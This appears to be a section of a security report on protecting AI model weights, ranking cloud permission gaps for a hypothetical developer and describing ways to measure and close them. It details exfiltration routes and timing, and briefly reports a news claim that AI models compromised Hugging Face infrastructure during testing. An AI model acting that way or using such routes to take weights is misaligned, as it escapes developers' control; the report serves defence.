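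In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the successor RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) keep the 2024 levels for weights and add a parallel set for the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. They argue that this knowledge is harder to protect because it exists in code, conversations and people's memories, while a developer can centralize weights on secure servers. But if a developer has copies in all nine kinds of weight store, it has not yet centralized its weights, and they are widely scattered too.

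Other publications give less detail about storage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic AI lab that restricts cloud storage, limits how much data employees' devices can send out and requires several people to approve access to especially sensitive assets. The modeled lab doesn't expect these controls to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, but others have made no public security commitments. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it gives third parties access to its most capable models through an API to keep the weights under control.

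No frontier developer has published a full account of how many copies of its weights exist, where they are and who can reach each one, so outsiders can't check a real developer for the gaps in permission graphs. The results below are for Quillfen, and the gaps could rank differently for a developer with different weight stores.

### Four tests

Whether a gap could hide a path to Quillfen's weights depends on four tests:

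1. Can the hidden grant deliver the weights or a usable copy?
2. Does encryption require a second permission that would block the reader?
3. Would a default run of each collector show the edge?
4. Which other record would reveal the access?

The first table covers every test except the one about collectors.

| Gap | Can it deliver the weights? | Does encryption block it? | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
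| Bucket policies and access points | Yes | Yes, unless the reader can use the key, as the vendor's role can | Access Analyzer findings for outsiders; logs of object reads, if enabled |
| KMS grants | Only to someone who can also read the encrypted files | No, because the grant is the second permission | The list of grants on each key; Access Analyzer findings for outsiders |
| Shared snapshots | Yes, if the disk contains weights | Often | The snapshot's list of accounts; Access Analyzer findings |
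| Replication | Yes, as a lasting copy | Not reliably, because a different key can protect the copy | The bucket's replication rule |
| Storage keys and signed links | Yes | No | Azure's activity log, for requests to list keys; storage access logs, if enabled |
| Kubernetes workload identity | Yes | No, because the training role can use the key | The cluster's roles; its audit log, if enabled |
| Skipped accounts | Yes, if the account contains a weight store or a principal that can reach one | Depends on the store | The organization's list of accounts; an administrator's list of Azure subscriptions |
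| Propagation delay | Yes, until the provider enforces the change | Only if the reader has also lost access to the key | Logs of reads after the change |

The second table shows what each collector would find with its default settings. A dash marks a gap specific to AWS, which AzureHound doesn't cover.

| Gap | AWSHound | PMapper | Cartography | AzureHound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket policies and access points | No, because the S3 module is off | Bucket policies in queries, but not access points | No | — |
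| KMS grants | Only for principals in the key's account | No | No permission edge | — |
| Shared snapshots | No | No | No permission edge | — |
| Replication | No | No | No permission edge | — |
| Storage keys and signed links | Not who holds one | Not who holds one | Not who holds one | Routes to the resource group, but not to the storage account |
| Kubernetes workload identity | The link to the AWS role, but not the researchers | No | Kubernetes data, if Quillfen connects the cluster | No |
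| Skipped accounts | No, but it logs accounts it can't enter | No | No | No |
| Propagation delay | No | No | No | No |

Running several collectors helps with some gaps. PMapper can consider the bucket policy that a default AWSHound run does not request, and Cartography can add data on the training cluster. But for shared snapshots and replication, even all four tools together would show no edge to whoever receives the copy.

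### A serious gap: keys to the Azure copy

Quillfen's second copy of the weights is in an Azure storage account. NetSPI explains that an account's keys give full access to its file shares as well as its blobs, so they would also expose any checkpoints Quillfen kept in a file share there.

Azure decrypts stored files for anyone who makes a valid request, so someone with a storage key needs no second permission to read them unless Quillfen encrypted them before uploading. This makes the Azure copy easier to take than the AWS copy, where a reader needs access to both the bucket and the encryption key.

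People who can get storage keys may not work on AI models at all. The 22 built-in roles that can list the keys include Disk Snapshot Contributor and VM Restore Operator, which an administrator might reasonably give to staff who manage backups. BloodHound would show no path from those staff to the storage account.

According to RAND, Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public in 2023 through an Azure access token that covered more data than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstations. RAND doesn't list model weights among the exposed data, but 38 terabytes could hold 38 copies of a one-terabyte model. A graph of role assignments wouldn't have shown who could use the token, because using it didn't require a role.

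### A gap that encryption can neutralize: a shared snapshot

Suppose a Quillfen engineer snapshots a training machine's disk, which contains a recent checkpoint, and accidentally shares the snapshot with the vendor's account. None of the four collectors would show by default that the snapshot was shared. Whether the vendor can read the checkpoint depends on how Quillfen encrypted the disk.

If the disk isn't encrypted, the vendor can read everything on it. The share would fail if the disk were encrypted with AWS's default disk key. Grzelak traced this to the key's policy, which allows use only from the owner's account and can't be edited by the customer.

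If Quillfen encrypted the data with its own key and the vendor couldn't use that key, the share would succeed but the vendor couldn't read the data. The missing edge would then be harmless, because the vendor would have no usable access.

Encryption gives less protection if Quillfen uses the same key for its disks and its release bucket. That key's policy already names the vendor's testing role, so the role might be able to use the snapshot, depending on which operations the policy allows. A separate key for the disks would avoid this.

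The protection can also disappear later. If an administrator created a KMS grant that let the vendor use the disk key, the forgotten share could become usable without any change to the snapshot. A defender who finds an unexpected share should therefore remove it even if the vendor can't currently read the data.

### A gap that matters only for minutes

A propagation delay can let an intruder keep reading weights after an administrator has removed their access. The amount they can take in that time is:

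share of the model copied = download speed × delay ÷ size of the model

RAND notes that some frontier models are already one terabyte or larger. At 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could copy 5 gigabytes, or 0.5% of a one-terabyte model, during the roughly four seconds that a deleted AWS access key keeps working. They could copy 750 gigabytes, or 75%, during the 10 minutes that Azure may take to enforce a change to a role assignment. At 1 gigabit per second, they could copy 7.5% in those 10 minutes.

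Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into specialized parts, and RAND warns that a partial copy, such as 25% of the weights, might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND also advises developers to assume that an intruder could shrink a model by storing each weight in 4 bits. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise treats compression as a way to make theft easier. An intruder would have to compress the weights before sending them out, so compression matters more on a machine they control than for a direct download from a bucket.

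But the delay adds only a few minutes to the time the intruder already had. An intruder with a week of read access could have copied the weights long before an administrator removed the permission. The delay matters mainly when responders act before the download finishes.

A limit on outgoing data would make the delay even less important. RAND suggests one arrangement for level 3 in which a server holding the weights sends out at most 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, an intruder would get less than 70 kilobytes in 10 minutes and would need about 285 years to copy one terabyte. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) similarly aims to slow the covert taking of weights, so that it requires days and years instead of minutes and hours.

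According to Grzelak, AWS returns a token when someone creates a KMS grant, and the recipient can use that token to exercise the permission before the grant has propagated. If the grant is permanent, the next collection can still find it. The main exception to these short delays is an Azure managed identity removed from a group, which may keep its access for hours.

### Ranking the gaps

The worst mistake Quillfen could make is failing to list the backups or checkpoints as weight stores, because then nobody will search for routes to them. This mistake isn't in the tables because it comes from the analyst rather than the collector, so improving the collector won't help.

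The ranking of the eight gaps for Quillfen depends on whether a gap gives access without another permission, how many people could use it, how long the access lasts, and how easily another record would reveal it.

1. Storage keys and signed links give direct access to the Azure copy. They have no encryption barrier, and no list shows who has copied a key.
2. Kubernetes workload identity gives researchers who can start the right programs access to both the files and the encryption key. It ranks lower because an administrator can list those researchers.
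3. Skipped accounts can hide every route through an account, and AzureHound can miss the entire subscription that holds the second copy. Quillfen can find such an omission by comparing the graph with a full list of accounts and subscriptions.
4. Replication creates a copy that Quillfen may be unable to recover. But an administrator has to set up the rule, and Quillfen can read it.
5. Bucket policies and access points can expose the release bucket, but a reader also needs the encryption key. Access Analyzer reports access from outside.
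6. KMS grants provide the missing permission to someone who can already read the encrypted files. They are useless on their own.
7. Shared snapshots can contain a complete copy, but encryption with a separate key blocks the recipient. This gap would rank near the top if Quillfen left its disks unencrypted.
8. Propagation delay usually adds little to access that an intruder already had.

The second group of principals may grow as AI systems do more of a developer's work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* models a lab where coding agents have access to some internal systems and the deployed model's access to internal resources can expand over time. If Quillfen let an agent start training jobs, that agent could have the same route to the weights as a researcher.

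A skeptic could argue that Quillfen should worry less about hidden grants and more about stolen credentials, which let an intruder follow edges that the graph already shows. RAND offers some support for this argument. It cites a Google Cloud finding that weak passwords account for nearly half of all security incidents in customers' accounts, and it describes dozens of AWS administrator keys that companies and universities had accidentally included in public software packages. An intruder with an administrator's key might need only a short, obvious route to the weights.

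A team should close the visible routes first, as the skeptic says, because it already knows where they are and an intruder can use them without any unusual grant. But RAND's figures cover how intruders get in, not which routes they take afterwards. A single route can involve both stolen credentials and a hidden grant. For example, someone who stole a researcher's credentials at Quillfen could start a program in the training cluster whether or not AWSHound showed that edge.

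The objection also supports the order of the list. Storage keys and Kubernetes come first partly because an intruder could exploit them with an ordinary employee's credentials. A KMS grant or a shared snapshot helps only an intruder who controls a principal or account that an administrator has given access.

Public incidents don't show which kind of route is more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, citing reports about Meta and Mistral, counts one or arguably two leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A leak isn't necessarily a theft. CNA's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (July 2026) reported that, during a security test, OpenAI's models had compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

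The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. To find out how often hidden grants matter, investigators would need to compare an intruder's route with the permission graph the victim had at the time.

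## How can omissions be measured and made harmless?

A team can find what its permission graph is missing before an intrusion by creating test grants and checking whether they appear, comparing collectors with each other, and comparing the graph with records of who has read the data. It can also change settings so that some grants stop working, whether or not anyone has found them.

### Planting known grants

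In a seeded test, a team creates harmless grants of every type it knows about, runs its collector and counts how many appear in the graph. Grzelak tested individual API calls this way, and Bishop Fox tested policy evaluation. Running the whole collector would test both. It could also reveal an edge that a comparison of two runs, like SpecterOps' test of AzureHound, would not show because both runs missed it.

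The result is the collector's recall:

recall = planted grants found ÷ grants planted

*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same measure for tools that look for known software vulnerabilities. It counts findings that are not on its reference list as false positives, but only relative to that list. A seeded test needs the same caution, because an edge that nobody planted could be the collector's mistake or a real grant that everyone had forgotten.

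Quillfen would need two test accounts, one inside its organization to hold empty resources and one outside to receive access. Grzelak's audit shows some of the requirements and limits of this setup. KMS rejects a grant to a role that doesn't exist, so the outside account needs a real role. A new bucket rejects a public access control list entry until the tester turns off two default protections. Bedrock guardrails have a policy that appears to allow sharing but rejects any outside account, so the tester can't create a test case for them.

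The test should also include traps, which are grants that give nobody access. For example, if a Kafka cluster uses IAM to identify callers, Kafka's own rules have no effect on those callers, so a Kafka rule there that names the outside role should not produce an edge.

Some access doesn't need a grant. If a cluster in AWS's Kafka service identifies callers by password or certificate, every authenticated principal can by default access any topic (a named stream of messages) that has no rules. Access can also continue after its grant is deleted. In Route 53, AWS's domain name service, an owner can authorize a private network in another account to use the owner's internal domain names. If the owner deletes the authorization after the network has connected, the connection remains but the record of the authorization is gone. A careful tester would therefore delete some of the planted grants and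 check what access remains.

A collector that finds 16 of 20 types of grant has a recall of 80%, but its graph may contain more or less than 80% of Quillfen's real edges. The graph could be missing 2% of Quillfen's grants or half of them, depending on how common the other four types are. Quillfen can't look up how common they are, because its collector can't find them.

An older method from software testing tries to get around this by planting test items in the real system. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace it to Mills, who proposed adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. If testers find the same share of real defects as of artificial ones, then:

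real total = real items found × items planted ÷ planted items found

If Quillfen planted 20 grants in its production accounts, and the collector found 16 of them along with 200 real ones, the estimate would be 250 real grants, with 50 missing from the graph. Briand and colleagues also report an objection from Musa and colleagues that artificial defects are much easier to find than natural ones. That would make the estimate too low. The objection applies at least as strongly to permissions, because a tester can plant only the types of grant they know about, and the collector's developers probably know about those too.

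High recall would support the people who build collectors, and even low recall would not refute them if new modules could raise it. Grzelak's view would gain support if a planted grant worked but no call available to the owner returned it. If Access Analyzer reported grants that the collectors missed, the team would have a reason to rely on AWS's analysis for those types of grant.

### Comparing two collectors

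A team can also estimate omissions without planting anything, by checking how much two collectors' findings overlap. This method, called capture-recapture, was developed in biology. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second group. If few animals in the second group have marks, the population is probably much larger than the first catch.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's use in software inspections to 1992. Each inspector searches the same document independently, and a defect that two inspectors find counts as a recapture. This report applies the method to permission graphs as an illustration, not as an established practice.

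Suppose two collectors look for principals that can reach Quillfen's weight stores. The first finds 60 edges and the second finds 50, with 40 in common.

| | Second collector found | Second collector missed |
|---|---|---|
| First collector found | 40 | 20 |
| First collector missed | 10 | x |

Together they have found 70 edges. If the collectors miss edges independently, the ratio between the rows should be the same in both columns:

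40 ÷ 10 = 20 ÷ x, so x = 5

The estimated total is 75, which is also 60 × 50 ÷ 40. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, got the best results from a version by Chapman that corrects for small samples. Here it gives almost the same answer:

(60 + 1) × (50 + 1) ÷ (40 + 1) − 1 ≈ 74.9

The method assumes that the population stays the same, so both collectors should run at about the same time. The team also has to remove false edges first, because an error that only one collector makes will raise the estimate. Matching the results can also take work if Access Analyzer is the second collector, because its newer call for listing findings doesn't include the principals. Grzelak's test account had 615 findings, and getting their principals that way would have taken 616 calls. An older call includes the principals but covers only external access.

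#### Why the estimate is too low

Collectors that rely on the same APIs don't miss edges independently. Suppose another 25 of Quillfen's edges depend on KMS grants, and neither collector requests those grants. The counts would still be 60, 50 and 40, and the estimate would still be 75, but the true total would be 100.

The estimate is also too low when some edges are merely hard to find. Suppose there are 50 easy edges and 50 hard ones, and each collector finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. El Emam and Laitenberger used these percentages for the most extreme difference between defects in their simulation. Each collector would find 50 edges, with about 41 in common, so the estimated total would be 61. Together the collectors would have found 59, so the team would expect to find two more edges when 41 were missing.

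Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected, and compared its estimates with the known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. Quillfen has only three collectors that cover AWS.

El Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using two inspectors, because they asked whether an estimate led to the right decision about reinspecting a document. They simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 situations, and Chapman's version did better than the usual practice of never reinspecting. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects, and their organization requires at least 57%. An estimate of 24 defects is 20% too low but still leads to the right decision to stop.

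If Quillfen set a stricter standard and required its collectors to find 95% of the edges to its weights, the pair with easy and hard edges would pass, because the 59 edges they found are 97% of the estimated 61. But they would have found only 59% of the actual edges. A large estimate of unseen edges is a good reason to keep looking, but a small estimate isn't enough reason to stop, since it can be this far off.

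Adding more tools of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared tools that search web applications for exposed credentials. All of them missed the same 27 of the 194 known credentials (13.9%), which only manual analysis found. Close agreement between collectors is therefore weak evidence for their builders' claims. It also isn't evidence against Grzelak's view, because a grant that no API returns would be missing from every collector's graph.

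### What access logs reveal

Access logs are more independent evidence because they record requests, whatever rule allowed them. For a weight store, the comparison is:

unexplained readers = principals that read the data − principals with an edge to it

If a role reads Quillfen's weights bucket but has no edge to it, either the graph is missing an edge or the role's access changed between the read and the collector's run. The team then has a principal and a time to investigate. Grzelak notes that CloudTrail also records which outside account is behind an entry in an S3 access control list, once someone uses the grant.

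The principal in the log isn't always the one who receives the data. An outsider's query through Lake Formation appears as a read by Quillfen's own registered role, and a request signed with an Azure account key doesn't identify a person.

Many of these logs are off by default, including Azure's storage logs and CloudTrail's records of object reads. The CloudTrail records also cost extra. Google Cloud's audit logs can provide similar evidence for its buckets. Logs of Kafka's access decisions are also off by default on AWS. CloudTrail never records changes to Kafka's own rules because those changes don't go through an AWS API.

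The number of records can be large. If Quillfen split a model into 200 files and 1,000 machines each loaded all of them, one restart would produce at least 200,000 reads. Quillfen could start with the accounts that hold weights, where a missing edge matters most.

An empty log may only mean that logging wasn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of a report by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a setting that turned off some of the company's safety filters for almost a year and stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. Storage logs could fail in a similar way, although the incident didn't involve them. A team can check that logging works by regularly reading a harmless test file and confirming that each read appears in the log.

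#### Grants that nobody has used

Even a perfect log can't reveal a grant that nobody has used. It can help estimate how much of the future traffic will come from readers that the team hasn't seen before. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) gives a simple formula for software defects. If users encounter defects n times, and s of those defects appear exactly once, then:

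estimated chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered defect = s ÷ n

On average, the estimate is at least as high as the true chance. In one set of simulations, it averaged 29.3% when the true chance was 27.7%.

By analogy, suppose Quillfen's logs contain 50,000 reads, and 10 combinations of principal and weight store appear only once. About 0.02% of future reads would then come from new combinations, assuming that future reads resemble past ones. That assumption would fail if an intruder discovered an unused grant. The low figure would mean that Quillfen had seen nearly all its ordinary readers, but it would give no information about unused grants.

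An unexplained read can support any of the three views, depending on its cause. If the team traces it to a grant that a new module could collect, it supports the people who build collectors. If they trace it to a record in someone else's account, it supports Grzelak. If Access Analyzer had already warned about it, it would support AWS.

### Settings that block hidden grants

Preventive settings can make up for what logs and collectors miss. If a resource control policy blocks a request, AWS refuses it even if a grant allows it. If Quillfen can show that a limit blocks every outsider, it doesn't need a complete list of grants to outsiders. It only needs to understand the limit and its exceptions.

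This strengthens the case for AWS's tools, because AWS enforces the limit and its solver can analyze what a policy allows. It also makes many of the grants harmless, but it doesn't refute Grzelak, because they remain unreadable.

#### Refusing outsiders

Quillfen could use a resource control policy to refuse requests from principals outside its organization. This would close the gaps from unnoticed bucket policies and from access points in other accounts. Some access would remain:

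- The testing vendor would need an exception. If the exception covered the vendor's whole account, the vendor could still choose which of its roles to admit.
- A stolen or shared access key would still work, because it belongs to a principal inside the organization.
- Lake Formation could still give outsiders data, because it reads the files with Quillfen's own role.
- The policy wouldn't protect copies in the management account, in another organization or in Azure.

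Quillfen should test the policy on each kind of weight store by granting access to its outside test account and confirming that AWS refuses the request. Working out which grants these policies block was the part of the audit that Grzelak couldn't do by hand. Plerion's product now does this for the grants it collects.

#### Disabling access control lists

On older buckets, the Bucket Owner Enforced setting disables every access control list, including hidden entries and the lists on individual files. BlockPublicAcls, one of the four Block Public Access settings, is not enough because it blocks new public entries but, as Grzelak points out, leaves existing entries in force.

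Bucket policies, access points and presigned URLs still work after this change, and an administrator with permission to change the setting can turn the lists back on. The setting can put Quillfen at a disadvantage in replication, because if the destination bucket belongs to another account and uses Bucket Owner Enforced, that account owns each copy as soon as it arrives.

#### Disabling Azure's shared keys

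Disabling shared keys on the Azure storage account would close most of the gap that ranked first for Quillfen, because copied keys and the links signed with them would stop working. Roles, including custom ones, would still grant access, and user delegation links would still work. Quillfen would first have to change any program that still signs in with a key. Someone who could edit the storage account's settings might also be able to allow keys again.

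#### Narrowing key policies

If reading a file also requires an encryption key, a narrow key policy can make a hidden bucket grant or shared snapshot useless. The policy should name the few roles that need to decrypt the weights. If it delegates that decision to the whole account, anyone who can change identity-based policies there may be able to add readers.

KMS grants are the main exception, so Quillfen would need to check existing grants and limit who can create new ones. A narrow key policy also wouldn't stop researchers from using the key if they can start a program under the training role, because that role needs it.

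### Limits on outbound data

If an intruder reaches the weights, a limit on outgoing data can slow the theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. Because the weights are large, a slow connection gives security staff and automated systems time to notice and block unusual traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult.

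A team can calculate a suitable limit from the time it needs to respond:

highest acceptable speed = largest acceptable loss ÷ time needed to stop the transfer

If Quillfen could accept losing 1% of a one-terabyte model and needed a day to stop a transfer, the limit would be about 116 kilobytes per second. If it could stop the transfer within an hour, the limit could be about 2.8 megabytes per second.

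These limits don't support any of the three views, because they work equally well whether the graph is good or bad. They reduce the damage from any gap whose route passes through the restricted network, such as the one in Quillfen's training cluster. But an intruder with an Azure storage key could download the second copy from Azure without using Quillfen's network, and someone could copy a shared snapshot to another AWS account without using it either.

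Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two other controls that address routes like these. Cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter, which could block replication to an outsider's bucket. Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved networks, even if the caller has valid credentials.

Anthropic's controls aren't designed to stop nation-state attackers with new methods or "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. On a permission graph, many of these insiders would have a legitimate path to a weight store.

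The 2025 report also says the company was still reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls, including the limits on outgoing data and storage locations. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell which exceptions remain.

An isolated network, with no outside connection, would give stronger protection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted this was feasible within one or two years. By October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had done less work on matching physical security. An isolated network would protect only the copies inside it, so a developer like Quillfen would still have to find its backups and checkpoints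 first.
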